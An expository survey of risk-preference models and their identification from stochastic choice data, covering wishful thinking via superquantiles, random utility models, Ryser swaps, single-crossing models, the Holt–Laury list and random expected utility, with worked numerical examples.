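If a gamble pays M with probability p and m otherwise, the person acts as if the chance of M were p/(1 − α), or 1 if that is smaller. They prefer the gamble to a sure c when this inflated chance exceeds q, so the cut-off is

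α* = 1 − p/q

provided q is larger than p. If q is smaller, even a realist takes the gamble and so does everyone else. This is the case for G against $50 with linear utility. If 60% of a population refuse G, as in the earlier example, some of them must have curved utility or be pessimists. Burgh and Melo say that their analysis extends easily to pessimism, but the model itself leaves it out.

Wishful thinkers can also be indifferent to outcomes they have ruled out. Everyone with α of at least 0.5 values an even chance of $100 or nothing the same as an even chance of $100 or $20. Hurwicz's problem with dominated options therefore applies again to part of the population.

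### The logit version

Burgh and Melo first give everyone the same α and make choice random by adding logit errors to the value of each option. In their illustration, one option pays a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other pays a sure 1. With linear utility and the noise parameter λ set to 1, a realist chooses the risky option 27% of the time. This probability reaches 50% at an α of about 0.62 and 68% at α = 0.9, and then climbs towards 100%.

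They also ask when the probability of choosing option a over option b rises with α throughout. Let Q_α(a) be the α-quantile of option a, the utility level above which its best 1 − α share of outcomes lies. Their condition is that, for every α,

E[max(u(a) − Q_α(a), 0)] ≥ E[max(u(b) − Q_α(b), 0)]

where E is the average under the true probabilities. The condition comes from the rate at which an option's value V rises with optimism:

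dV/dα = (1 − α)^(−2) × E[max(u − Q_α, 0)]

Option a must gain value at least as fast as b at every level of optimism, α. One of the paper's corollaries gives the derivative of value with respect to α a factor of (1 − α)^(−1), but the exponent should be −2, as in the paper's later proof of the monotonicity condition. A gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing confirms this. For α up to 0.75, its value is 5/(1 − α), which has a slope of 20 at α = 0.5. The average excess over the quantile is 5, and multiplying it by (1 − α)^(−2) gives 20, while the printed exponent gives 10. The error doesn't affect the condition, because the factor is positive and the same for both options.

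A sure sum never exceeds its own quantile, so its side of the inequality is zero and the condition always holds when a gamble is compared with a sure sum. More optimism raises the value of the gamble without changing the value of the sure sum. Additive noise made the riskier option more popular again at high levels of risk aversion, but it does not do so here.

### A population of optimists

Burgh and Melo suggest treating α as a random parameter that varies across the population, but leave this to future research. The calculations below extend their model in this way and are not a published theorem.

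In the earlier choice between the normally distributed payoff and a sure 1, but without noise, the risky option is worth φ(z)/(1 − α), where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. This equals 1 when z is about 0.30, so the cut-off is near α = 0.62. If α is uniform between 0 and 1, about 38% of people are above it and take the risk.

Only 16% of the payoffs are above 1, but the best 38% average 1. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, call this 38% the buffered probability of exceedance and use it to measure the risk of large losses. When α is uniform, it is also the share of the population that takes the risk.

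The table compares two populations for several sure sums. In the first, α is uniformly distributed. In the second, low values of α are more common, with 1 − F(α) = (1 − α)² and an average α of 1/3.

| Sure sum | Cut-off α* | Take the risk, α uniform | Take the risk, α mostly low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 70% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 38% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 17% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 6% | 0.3% |

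A researcher can't learn anything about α by offering sure sums below 0, because everyone takes the risk. The researcher also has to allow for errors in people's choices. If people in the uniform population chose with the logit errors described above, about 47% would take the risk over a sure 1. Someone who ignored the errors would conclude that 47% of people have α above 0.62, when only 38% do.

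Burgh and Melo apply their model to firms that must pay a cost k to enter a market with uncertain profits. A firm enters if the superquantile of its profit, the average of its best outcomes, exceeds k. In one case, profits follow a Pareto distribution, so large profits are rare but can be enormous, especially when the shape parameter β is low. They print the superquantile as (1 − 1/β) times the quantile at α, which can't be right because it would make the average of the best outcomes lower than the worst of them. Averaging the quantiles from α to 1 gives β/(β − 1) times the quantile at α, and Norton and colleagues derive the same factor.

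The error carries over into the entry rule and greatly affects how many firms enter. Suppose gross profits are at least 1, β = 2 and entry costs 4. With the correct factor, firms enter if their α is above 0.75, so a quarter of them enter if α is uniform. Under the printed rule, they would need an α above 0.984, and fewer than 2% would enter. The error also reverses the effect of the tail, since the correct factor is larger when β is low and extreme profits are more common.

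### Pairs with two cut-offs

When both options are risky, the most and least optimistic people may choose one option while those in between choose the other. Suppose A pays 100 with probability 0.01 and 5 otherwise, and B pays 20 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise. With linear utility, A is worth 5 + 0.95/(1 − α) for α up to 0.99. B is worth 5/(1 − α) for α up to 0.75 and 20 for higher α.

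Realists prefer A because its average payoff is higher, 5.95 against 5. A little optimism favours B, since it inflates the chance of 20. But once α reaches 0.75, the person is already certain of winning 20 and B can't look any better, while the prize of 100 keeps gaining weight in A. People therefore choose A if their α is below 0.19 or above about 0.94:

share choosing A = F(0.19) + 1 − F(0.94)

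If α is uniform, about 25% of people choose A. The same share could arise if only realists chose A, or only extreme optimists. Suppose 25% of people have α = 0.1 in one population and α = 0.95 in another, and everyone else has α = 0.5. If A's smaller prize is lowered from 5 to 4, nobody in the first population still chooses A, because its average payoff has fallen to 4.96 and B is now better even for a realist. In the second population, everyone who chose A still does.

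A menu offering A or a sure 20 can separate the two groups. Only people with α above 0.94 prefer A in that menu, so A's share there is the second part of the sum, and subtracting it from A's share against B gives the share of realists. Adding noise to the values of A and B would not make the probability of choosing A move in only one direction as α rises. The pair fails Burgh and Melo's condition, and in their logit model that probability falls until α reaches 0.75 and then rises.

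The same reasoning qualifies their claim that wishful thinkers like skewed gambles, with a small chance of a very good outcome. They compare an option that has a long tail of good outcomes with its mirror image, which has the same average but a long tail of bad outcomes. At α = 0.8 the first option is worth 0.40 and the second 0.23, but at α = 0.2 the first is worth −0.19 and the second −0.15. Mild optimists mainly leave out the worst outcomes, which raises the value of the second option more than the first. The preference switches at exactly α = 0.5, because the best half of any option's outcomes is as far above the average as the worst half is below it. If α is uniform, half the population therefore prefers the option with the long tail of bad outcomes.

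### Can choices reveal wishful thinking?

Burgh and Melo state that choice data alone cannot distinguish wishful thinking from expected utility. If they were right, no set of lottery choices could show that α varies. They rely on a proposition in their companion paper, *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023), that a wishful thinker chooses like an expected-utility maximiser with a transformed utility function.

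But the transformed utility contains a number that depends on the option, which in the model with a belief limit is the option's quantile. Ten dollars from one gamble can therefore have a different utility from ten dollars from another. The proposition holds in their framework, where utility may depend on the action as well as the outcome, but this much freedom makes any ranking of options compatible with expected utility. One could give every outcome of an option a utility equal to the option's overall value. For lotteries over money, expected utility normally requires each sum to have the same utility whichever lottery it comes from, and under that requirement choice data can distinguish the two models.

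If losing tickets pay nothing, someone with α = 0.5 and linear utility prefers a 50% chance of 10 to a sure 9, because they are certain of winning the 10. They also prefer a 50% chance of 9 to a 25% chance of 10, because they value the first at 9 and the second at 5. An expected-utility model cannot produce both choices. With u(0) normalized to 0, the first choice requires ½u(10) > u(9), but the second requires ½u(9) > ¼u(10), or u(9) > ½u(10).

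The contradiction also appears in population shares, so the researcher doesn't need to observe the same people twice. In any population of expected-utility maximisers who choose without error, everyone who takes the 50% chance of 10 in the first menu would take the 25% chance of 10 in the second. The share choosing the 50% chance of 10 and the share choosing the 50% chance of 9 must therefore add up to 100%, apart from ties. In a population of wishful thinkers with uniform α and linear utility, these shares are 56% and 72%. The extra 28% are people with α between 0.44 and 0.72, who make both choices.

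The common-ratio effect, identified by Maurice Allais, is the best-known violation of expected utility in such menus, and it goes in the opposite direction. People who show it take the sure sum in the first menu and the lower-probability gamble in the second, which pushes the total below 100%. Burgh and Melo's superquantile rule cannot produce this pattern for any α or any curvature of the utility function.

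Their remark is correct for a smoother version of wishful thinking that the companion paper also covers. There the cost of distorting beliefs grows gradually, in proportion to a standard measure of the distance between two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If δ is the weight on this cost, a person values an option at

δ log E[e^(u/δ)]

This rule ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does with the same utility function, e^(u/δ), for every option. With log utility and δ = 2, that function is √x, so the person makes the same choice in every menu as a realist with CRRA utility and ω = 0.5. If both curvature and δ vary across people, lottery choices reveal only how the two combine. Burgh and Melo suggest that data on people's beliefs could help separate them.

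### When curvature and optimism both vary

Burgh and Melo combine the superquantile rule with CARA utility and find that risk aversion matters less as optimism grows, because a more optimistic person considers fewer bad outcomes. It still matters at moderate optimism. When people choose between the normally distributed payoff and a sure 1, replacing linear utility with CARA utility (ω = 1) raises the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.68. If α is uniform, the share taking the risk falls from 38% to 32%.

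When the choice is between G and $50, a realist with ω = 1 is indifferent, and so is someone with ω = 2 and α = 0.25, or with ω = 3 and α = 0.375. If 40% of people choose G, the researcher learns only that 40% of people are on one side of a curve through these points.

Varying the sure sum was enough when only one parameter varied, but it does not solve the problem here. In a population of realists with ω spread between 0 and 2, each person has the same certainty equivalent for G as a possible person with ω = 2 and some α between 0 and 0.375. Replacing every realist with this counterpart leaves the share choosing G unchanged at every sure sum, so the shares cannot distinguish this population, which varies only in risk aversion, from one that varies only in optimism.

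Changing the gamble's probabilities does separate them. The table shows how the certainty equivalents of two people who both value G at $50 vary with the chance of getting $100 rather than $25.

| Chance of $100 | ω = 1, α = 0 | ω = 2, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $35.36 | $33.33 |
| 50% | $50 | $50 |
| 75% | $70.71 | $100 |

When the chance of winning is 75%, the optimist is certain of winning and turns down a sure $99. Among people who don't enjoy risk for its own sake (ω of at least 0), only those with α above 0.24 would do this, and everyone with α above 0.25 would. The researcher can therefore use the share who turn down the $99 to estimate how many people have α above about 0.25, almost regardless of how ω is distributed. Repeating this with other chances of winning gives the whole distribution of α. Probably few real people would turn down $99 on these terms, which suggests that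 a strict limit on beliefs is too crude. Some of those who did would have made a mistake, so the researcher would also need to estimate the tremble.

Once the researcher knows the distribution of α, they can then look for that of ω. A person takes the gamble when (1 − α)q is below p, where q depends only on ω if the sure sum is fixed. Varying p while keeping the sure sum fixed therefore reveals the distribution of the product (1 − α)q. If optimism and risk aversion are independent in the population, the average of the product's kth power equals the average of (1 − α)^k times the average of q^k. The average of (1 − α)^k is already known, so dividing by it gives the average of q^k. These averages, taken for every k, determine the distribution of q and therefore of ω.

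If cautious people also tend to be less optimistic, this division gives the wrong answer. Having the same people choose from both kinds of menu would help show how strongly the two traits are correlated.

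## Different populations that produce the same choice frequencies

Optimism and risk aversion were hard to separate partly because choice shares reveal little about which attitudes occur together in the same person. If people may rank the options in any order, the same difficulty arises with as few as four options, even when a researcher knows the exact shares in every menu.

A person with the ranking abcd likes option a best, then b, then c, then d. Fishburn (1998) compared two populations. In one, half the people have the ranking abcd and half have badc. In the other, half have abdc and half have bacd. The populations have no ranking in common, but they produce the same choice shares in all eleven menus of two or more options. Everyone in both populations prefers a and b to c and d, so choices split evenly between a and b when a menu has both, and everyone chooses the one available when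 it has only one. The only other menu is {c, d}, where choices also split evenly in both populations.

The two populations differ only in who prefers c to d. In the first, the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, while in the second they prefer d to c. The shares show that half the people prefer a to b and half prefer c to d, but not whether these are the same people. Offering both menus to the same people and recording each person's choices would settle this, but a stochastic choice rule doesn't include who made which choice.

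### The same problem with lotteries

Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, discuss four lotteries that can have the same structure:

- a: $10 or $20 with equal probability
- b: $5 or $25 with equal probability
- c: $20 with probability 0.75, otherwise $10
- d: $25 with probability 0.75, otherwise $5

Under CRRA utility, a person with ω = 1 ranks the four lotteries cdab, one with ω = 0.5 ranks them dcab, and one who enjoys risk, with ω = −0.5, ranks them dcba. No expected-utility maximiser who likes money has the ranking cdba, which puts b above a but c above d. For someone who prefers b to a, the benefit of getting $25 instead of $20 outweighs the loss of getting $5 instead of $10 when the two are equally likely. The benefit outweighs the loss by even more when the better prize is three times as likely, so this person also prefers d to c.

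Suppose half the people in one population have ω = 1 and half have ω = −0.5, while in a second population half have ω = 0.5 and half have the ranking cdba. Everyone in the first population obeys expected utility and half of the second violates it, yet the shares are the same in every menu of these lotteries. Shares can reveal some violations. For instance, if more people preferred b to a than preferred d to c, some of them would have to violate expected utility. But here both shares are one half, so they don't reveal the violations in the second population.

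A researcher who assumes expected utility from the start doesn't face this ambiguity. Only five rankings of the four lotteries are then possible, and Caradonna and Turansick show that the shares determine how many people hold each.

### What the shares determine

Falmagne (1978) worked out how much information the shares contain. For every option, they determine how many people rank exactly a given set of other options above it. Consider the people who rank c third, below a and b but above d. Their share of the population is

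P(c from {c, d}) − P(c from {a, c, d}) − P(c from {b, c, d}) + P(c from {a, b, c, d})

The first term is the share of people who prefer c to d. The next two terms subtract those who also prefer c to a or to b, and the last term adds back those subtracted twice. The result is one half in both of Fishburn's populations. Two populations are observationally equivalent exactly when all such numbers are the same for both.

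*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) represents this as a flow. Each person starts with all the options and removes their favourite, then their next favourite, until nothing is left, so every ranking is a path. In Fishburn's example, half the people reach the set {c, d} by removing a and then b, and the other half by removing b and then a. Half of all the people then remove c next, and half remove d. The choice frequencies determine how many people take each step, but not how many of those who removed a before b go on to remove c next.

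### Swapping the lower parts of two rankings

We can turn one of Fishburn's populations into the other by pairing each person who ranks abcd with one who ranks badc and exchanging the lower halves of their rankings, which gives abdc and bacd. The same exchange is possible between any two rankings with the same options in their top k places. It doesn't change how many rankings place exactly a given set of options above a given option, so by Falmagne's result every option keeps the same share in every menu.

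Caradonna and Turansick call this a Ryser swap. Their main theorem is that two populations are observationally equivalent if and only if a finite series of swaps turns one into the other. Some pairs need more than one swap. For example, suppose a third of the people have the ranking abcdef, a third have baefcd and a third have cdbafe. Swapping the last four places between the first two rankings gives abefcd and bacdef. The ranking bacdef now has the same top four options as cdbafe, in a different order, so their last two places can be swapped too, giving bacdfe and cdbaef.

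The theorem also limits what a population could look like. In another of their examples, voters rank four transport policies, with 25% holding the ranking abcd, 25% badc, 37.5% abdc and 12.5% bacd. The people with the ranking abdc are suburban commuters, and a policymaker wants to know how many there are. Swaps must move equal numbers of abdc and bacd voters into the other two groups, or the reverse. Moving as many as possible out leaves 25% with the ranking abdc, and moving as many as possible in raises this to 62.5%. Polls on every menu of policies are therefore consistent with any share of suburban commuters from 25% to 62.5%, but no other.

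### When only one population fits

Some choice frequencies can come from only one population, even when the model allows every ranking. If half the people rank abcd and the other half rank dcba, no other population gives the same frequencies. The two rankings never have the same set of options in their top one, two or three places, so swapping their lower parts can't produce another population with the same frequencies.

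Turansick proves that a population is the only one that fits its choice shares unless two of its rankings have the same options in their top group but order the options differently both within that group and below it. This can't happen with three options or fewer, so the population is always unique. With four or more, a population that contains every possible ranking is never unique.

Turansick shows that choice frequencies determine which rankings people hold only when they also determine how many people hold each. If more than one population fits the data, at least two of those populations differ in which rankings they contain.

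Turansick's test implies that if the logit formula describes the choice shares from every menu of four or more options, many different random-preference models describe them too. A perfect logit fit is therefore no evidence that people share one utility function and make errors, and it doesn't identify a single mixture of preferences.

### How few rankings an identified model can contain

One remedy is to allow only some rankings. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, ask how many a model can keep if the shares are always to determine how many people hold each. With n options, the answer is at most

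(n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2

The limit on the number of rankings comes from counting free weights and independent shares. A menu of k options provides k − 1 independent shares, because the shares add up to one. Over all menus drawn from n options, the total is (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 1. A model with m rankings has m − 1 free weights, since the weights also add up to one. If a model has more free weights than there are independent shares, then at least two different sets of weights must produce the same shares. Chambers and Turansick show that some models reach the limit.

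| Options | Possible rankings | Most in an identified model | Most in a single-crossing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 11 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 37 |

With nine options, an identified model must rule out more than 99.5% of the possible rankings. This sounds worse than it is for research on risk, because expected utility with one parameter already rules out nearly all of them. But staying below the limit isn't enough. Fishburn's example uses only four rankings out of 24, and a model that allows those four is not identified. (The last column of the table refers to a model in which preferences follow one another in a fixed order, discussed below.)

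### A known list of types

Suppose a researcher knows that everyone has an ω of 0, 0.5 or 1 and wants to find the share of each type. People choose between a sure $5 and the earlier long shot, then between a sure $5 and the coin toss for $2 or $10. The risk-neutral type takes both gambles, the middle type takes only the coin toss, and the most cautious type takes neither.

We can draw each type as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities of taking the long shot and the coin toss: (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The observed shares are the average of these points, weighted by each type's share of the population. Because the points form a triangle, every point inside it corresponds to exactly one set of weights. If 30% take the long shot and 70% take the coin toss, the three types make up 30%, 40% and 30% of the population.

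In general, the weights are identified exactly when the types' points are affinely independent, meaning that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. Adding a type with ω = 0.3 breaks this condition because it makes the same choices as the type with ω = 0.5. Adding a menu with a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5 restores the condition.

Identification fails for a different reason in Fishburn's example, where the four types all choose differently. Plotting each type's choice from {a, b} against its choice from {c, d} puts the types at the four corners of a square. One population is split equally between the types at two opposite corners, and the other is split equally between the remaining two types. Both populations average to the centre of the square, so they produce the same choice frequencies. More menus don't help, because all four types rank the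 same pair above the other. Dropping any one type leaves a triangle, in which each point corresponds to only one mixture, so a model with only three of the types is identified.

So far, each type has made its choices without error. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, let each type choose randomly from a single menu and assume the researcher knows only which options each type might choose. Their condition is that each type can be assigned a different option that it sometimes chooses. If such an assignment exists, different weights on the types produce different choice shares for almost all values of the types' choice probabilities. If there is exactly one such assignment, this holds for all values.

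For instance, suppose a cautious type takes only the $5, a middle type takes either the $5 or the coin toss, and a bold type might take any of the three options. Then the only possible assignment pairs the cautious type with the $5, the middle type with the coin toss and the bold type with the long shot. The condition also implies that a choice between two options can identify the weights of at most two types. If both types sometimes choose each option, identification fails only when they choose each option with the same probability.

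The researcher still needs the choice probabilities to calculate the weights. Suppose 10% of people take the long shot. The bold type then makes up 10% of the population if it always takes the long shot, but 20% if it does so half the time. Kops and colleagues also give conditions under which the researcher can work out both the weights and the probabilities from choices on several occasions.

### Types that follow one order

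When people differ in a single trait, the researcher may not need to know the types in advance. In *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017) start with an order of the options, such as from riskiest to safest. They assume that the types can also be ordered, so that moving up through them reverses the preference between any two options at most once, and always towards the safer one. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each new type must reverse at least one, so the table allows at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 types.

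Two conditions on the shares characterise this model:

- Monotonicity: adding an option to a menu never raises the share of an option that was already there.
- Centrality: when a menu contains three options and somebody chooses the middle one, removing either extreme option leaves the share of the other extreme unchanged.

The earlier choice between the long shot, the coin toss and $5 satisfied both when ω varied. Logit satisfies Monotonicity but not Centrality, since under logit removing the $5 raised the long shot's share. (Monotonicity here concerns adding options, whereas the earlier property of monotone models concerned what happens as ω rises.)

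If the shares from all menus satisfy both conditions, exactly one single-crossing population fits them. Single crossing adds the information missing from the shares, which is how preferences are combined within each person. Under this assumption, everyone who takes the long shot over $5 also takes the coin toss over $5, so each group of risk takers contains the next, and the group sizes are enough to describe the population.

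However, the answer depends on the assumed order. Turansick points out that ordering Fishburn's options a, b, c, d selects the population with the rankings abcd and badc, while the order a, b, d, c selects the other one. Both orders fit the data perfectly. In the voter example, the same two orders put the share of suburban commuters at 25% and 62.5%, the two ends of the range. The single-crossing assumption therefore picks an extreme population, and we can't tell from the choice shares whether it is the right extreme. For risk aversion, there is at least a good reason to choose one order over another.

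A random-preference model can explain some data that no single-crossing model can. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu, in *Progressive Random Choice* (2021), keep the order and find unique weights, but some of their types may make choices that follow no consistent ranking. Caradonna and Turansick instead use the order to decide which way to make each swap. Their method selects exactly one population of consistent rankings for any data that a random-preference model can explain. If a single-crossing model also explains the data, the method selects the same population as that model.

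Experiments rarely include every menu. *Random Utility Models with Ordered Types and Domains* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2023) therefore allows any collection of menus, but requires the researcher to choose the family of utility functions first, such as CRRA. The options that people might choose in each menu must form ordered pairs. If every type that chooses one option also chooses a particular option in another menu, the second option's share must be at least as large as the first's. Some mixing distribution fits the data if and only if this holds for all options and for groups of options within a menu.

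For example, the long shot has a lower cut-off against the coin toss than against $5. If 25% chose it over the coin toss but only 22% chose it over $5, no mixing distribution of CRRA types could produce both shares. When two menus have the same cut-off, their shares must be equal.

### Ten choices and the space between cut-offs

Even when a model fits, choices from ten ordered pairs identify at most ten points on the mixing distribution, one at each cut-off. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the share of people below ω can rise in any way between two neighbouring cut-offs.

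Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, introduced a widely used list of ten choices. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Most people choose A at the top of the list and switch to B further down. A risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows and then switches. In the last row, B is certain to pay more, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, and the row has no risk-aversion cut-off.

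The table gives the published CRRA cut-offs and the share of people below each one, for the 175 participants in the initial sessions at low stakes. Holt and Laury classified everyone by their number of safe choices, even the few who switched back from B to A.

| Row | Chance of higher prize | Cut-off ω* | Share below cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | −0.95 | 1% |
| 3 | 30% | −0.49 | 2% |
| 4 | 40% | −0.15 | 8% |
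| 5 | 50% | 0.15 | 34% |
| 6 | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |
| 7 | 70% | 0.68 | 83% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.97 | 96% |
| 9 | 90% | 1.37 | 99% |

Since 34% of people are below 0.15 and 60% are below 0.41, the median must lie between these two values, whatever the shape of the distribution. Sampling error is unlikely to change this, because the two shares are 16 and 10 percentage points away from one half, and with 175 people their standard errors are about four points. To narrow the range, an experimenter would need another menu with a cut-off between 0.15 and 0.41.

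The choice frequencies place no such limits on the mean. The 1% of people above 1.37 could have ω = 1.5 or ω = 1,000 without changing any choice on the list, and each increase of 100 in their ω adds 1 to the population mean. Likewise, lower values of ω among the 1% below −0.95 could reduce the mean without limit. If nobody had ω below −2 or above 5, the mean would have to lie between about 0.17 and 0.50. Raising the upper limit on ω to 50 would raise the top of this range to 0.95.

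A normal distribution of ω with a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.39 matches every share in the table to within four percentage points. Moving the top 1% of the distribution to ω = 100 raises the mean to about 1.3, but the new distribution fits just as well.

For many purposes, the average certainty equivalent of a gamble is a better thing to estimate than the mean of ω. People with ω = 5 and ω = 1,000 make nearly the same choices, since both care about little except the worst prize. A gamble's certainty equivalent lies between its worst and best prizes, so its average is bounded even if ω is not. For an even chance of $3.85 or $0.10, the shares in the table imply an average certainty equivalent between about $1.35 and $1.72, however extreme the tails of ω are.

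Adding menus doesn't necessarily solve the problem in the tails. In the 2020 version of *Random utility models with ordered types and domains*, Apesteguia and Ballester analysed the choices of 87 students who each faced 108 menus built from nine lotteries. Under CRRA utility, these menus had 29 different cut-offs, from −4.15 to 4.71. The fitted model, which included a tremble, still put 36% of people above the highest cut-off and 12% below the lowest.

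The numbers also depend on the utility family. Because all rows of the Holt and Laury list use the same four prizes, an expected-utility maximiser chooses B when the odds of the higher prize exceed

[u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / [u(3.85) − u(2.00)]

The list therefore reveals only the distribution of this ratio. Under CRRA utility, the median corresponds to a risk aversion of 0.15 to 0.41, and under CARA utility, to about 0.10 to 0.30 per dollar. Both utility functions fit the ten choices equally well. If people also weight probabilities unevenly, neither range measures curvature alone. For example, someone with linear utility makes the safe choice in the fifth row if they treat the 50% chance of the higher prize as less than about 45%.

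Changing the stakes tests CRRA, because multiplying every prize by the same number leaves all the cut-offs unchanged. Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid them in cash. Of the 150 people who faced these higher stakes, 84 became more risk averse and 20 became less risk averse. The share with a coefficient below 0.41 fell to 38%, and 61% were below 0.68, so the median moved to between 0.41 and 0.68. No single mixing distribution of CRRA types can produce both the low-stakes and the high-stakes shares.

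## Uniqueness theorems for choices between lotteries

The ten choices on the Holt and Laury list reveal only the distribution of one ratio of utility differences. Other lotteries over the same four prizes would reveal more. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) proved in *Random Expected Utility* that the share of people choosing each lottery from every possible menu would determine the whole distribution of utility functions, without assuming a functional form such as CRRA.

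### Random expected utility

Theirs is a random-preference model in which every preference obeys expected utility. It has a finite list of prizes, and menus can contain any lotteries over those prizes. The utility functions need not belong to any family, and the prizes need not even be money. A stochastic choice rule can come from such a model if and only if it satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: as in single-crossing models, a new option never raises the share of an existing one.
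- Linearity: mixing every lottery in a menu with the same further lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the shares unchanged.
- Extremeness: nobody chooses a lottery that is a mixture of other lotteries in the menu.
- Mixture continuity: the shares change without jumps as the proportions of a mixture change.

Linearity is the population version of the independence axiom of expected utility. If 40% of people choose the lottery G over $50, linearity requires that 40% also choose a 50% chance of G over a 50% chance of $50, with nothing otherwise. The common-ratio effect violates this, and a later section describes experiments that test it.

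Extremeness rules out choosing a compromise only when it is a mixture of the other options. An even chance of getting either the long shot or the sure $5 has an expected utility exactly halfway between theirs, so nobody would strictly prefer it to both. The coin toss for $2 or $10 isn't a mixture of those two options, which is why it could attract 48% of one earlier population.

None of the axioms follows from the other three. In *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer give a counterexample for each. The one for Linearity has a single prize, and lotteries differ only in the chance of winning it. The share of people who choose the lottery with the best chance in the menu equals that chance, and everyone else chooses the lottery with the worst. So everyone picks a certain win over a 50% chance, but only half pick a 50% chance over a 25% chance, although the second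 menu halves the chances in the first.

### Reading utilities from small shifts

The uniqueness theorem is that at most one distribution of utility functions fits a given stochastic choice rule. Lin has a short proof for money prizes, which is easiest to follow with the four prizes $0, $25, $50 and $100. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, two numbers describe each person's utility function, u₁ = u($25) and u₂ = u($50), and a joint distribution of these pairs describes the population.

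Start from a base lottery that gives every prize some probability, say 25% each. Then offer a slightly different lottery as the alternative. It raises the probability of $25 by εr₁ and that of $50 by εr₂, lowers the probability of $100 by εt, and adjusts the probability of $0 so that the total is still one. Any of these changes can be negative. The shift changes a person's expected utility by ε(r₁u₁ + r₂u₂ − t), so

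share keeping the base lottery = share of people with r₁u₁ + r₂u₂ < t

The size of the shift, ε, doesn't affect who keeps the base lottery, so the researcher can choose ε small enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. Varying t while holding r₁ and r₂ fixed gives the distribution of r₁u₁ + r₂u₂. Repeating this for other values of r₁ and r₂ gives the distribution of every linear combination of the two utilities.

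The last step uses the Cramér–Wold theorem, which states that the distributions of all linear combinations of several random numbers determine their joint distribution. Each pair of values for r₁ and r₂ gives the distribution of one such combination in the population, and only one joint distribution is consistent with all of them. A CT scanner similarly reconstructs a cross-section of the body from X-ray images taken at many angles.

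A few kinds of comparison are not enough to identify the mixture. Suppose half the people in one population have utilities (u₁, u₂) = (0.4, 0.7) for $25 and $50, and half have (0.5, 0.8). In a second population, half have (0.4, 0.8) and half have (0.5, 0.7). A researcher who offers sure sums against various chances of $100 learns that, in both populations, half the people find $25 as good as a 40% chance of $100 and the other half find it as good as a 50% chance. The results for $50 also match. The researcher can tell the populations apart by offering the base lottery against one that pays $0 with probability 8%, $25 and $50 with probability 45% each, and $100 with probability 2%. People choose the base lottery if u₁ + u₂ is below 1.15, which is true of half the first population and nobody in the second.

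### Why mixtures reveal joint choices

The two populations differ only in which utilities occur together, the same kind of information that was missing in Fishburn's example. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, explains why we can infer this information from choices under expected utility. Suppose one menu offers a sure $25 or a 45% chance of $100, and another offers a sure $50 or a 75% chance of $100. People choose a plan, which is one option from each menu, and a coin toss decides which choice counts. Each plan is itself a lottery, so the four plans form a single menu.

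| Plan | Resulting lottery | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 and $50 | 50% $25, 50% $50 | 50% | 0% |
| $25 and the 75% chance | 50% $25, 37.5% $100, 12.5% $0 | 0% | 50% |
| The 45% chance and $50 | 50% $50, 22.5% $100, 27.5% $0 | 0% | 50% |
| Both chances | 60% $100, 40% $0 | 50% | 0% |

By the independence axiom, a person's best plan consists of their best option from each menu. The share of people choosing a plan is therefore the share who would choose its options from both menus, even though each person needs to choose only once. Fishburn's four options, and the four lotteries that resembled them, did not include such mixtures.

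### How rich the menus must be

The proof uses only the part of the stochastic choice rule that covers menus of two lotteries, one of which is always the same base lottery. The other lottery can always be close to the base, but the proof needs infinitely many such menus. A finite set of menus reveals only finitely many points on the distributions of finitely many combinations, which leaves gaps like those between the cut-offs of the ten-row list.

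Menus of two lotteries are enough because everyone agrees that $100 is better than $0. Suppose instead that the prizes are not money, and that for every person there is another with exactly the opposite ranking of the lotteries. Every menu of two lotteries then splits evenly, so these choices don't reveal what the rankings are. Lin notes that menus of three lotteries near a single base lottery solve this problem.

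A more practical difficulty is that the theorem assumes people act on even the smallest advantage. In the example above, the people who keep the base lottery gain 0.01 in expected utility, as much as they would from an extra one-percentage-point chance of $100. A larger shift in the same direction would increase the gain, but the shift can't go much further because the shifted lottery has only a 2% chance of $100 left. If people make mistakes when two lotteries are nearly equal, mistakes will be most common in these menus, and the theorem does not allow for them.

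### Disappointment aversion

Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, from 1991, adds one number to expected utility. A prize is disappointing if its utility is no higher than the value of the lottery as a whole, and the person gives disappointing prizes 1 + β times their normal weight. If D is the total probability of the disappointing prizes, the value v of a lottery solves

v = [sum of p·u over the better prizes + (1 + β) × sum of p·u over the disappointing prizes] / (1 + βD)

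The lottery's value appears on both sides of the equation because it determines which prizes are disappointing. With β = 0 this is expected utility, and a positive β means people dislike lotteries that might disappoint them.

Someone with linear utility and β = 1 values an 80% chance of $45 at $30, so they prefer a sure $32. But they value a 25% chance of $32 at $4.57 and a 20% chance of $45 at $5, so they choose the riskier of the two. This switch is the common-ratio effect, which the superquantile rule for wishful thinkers could not produce.

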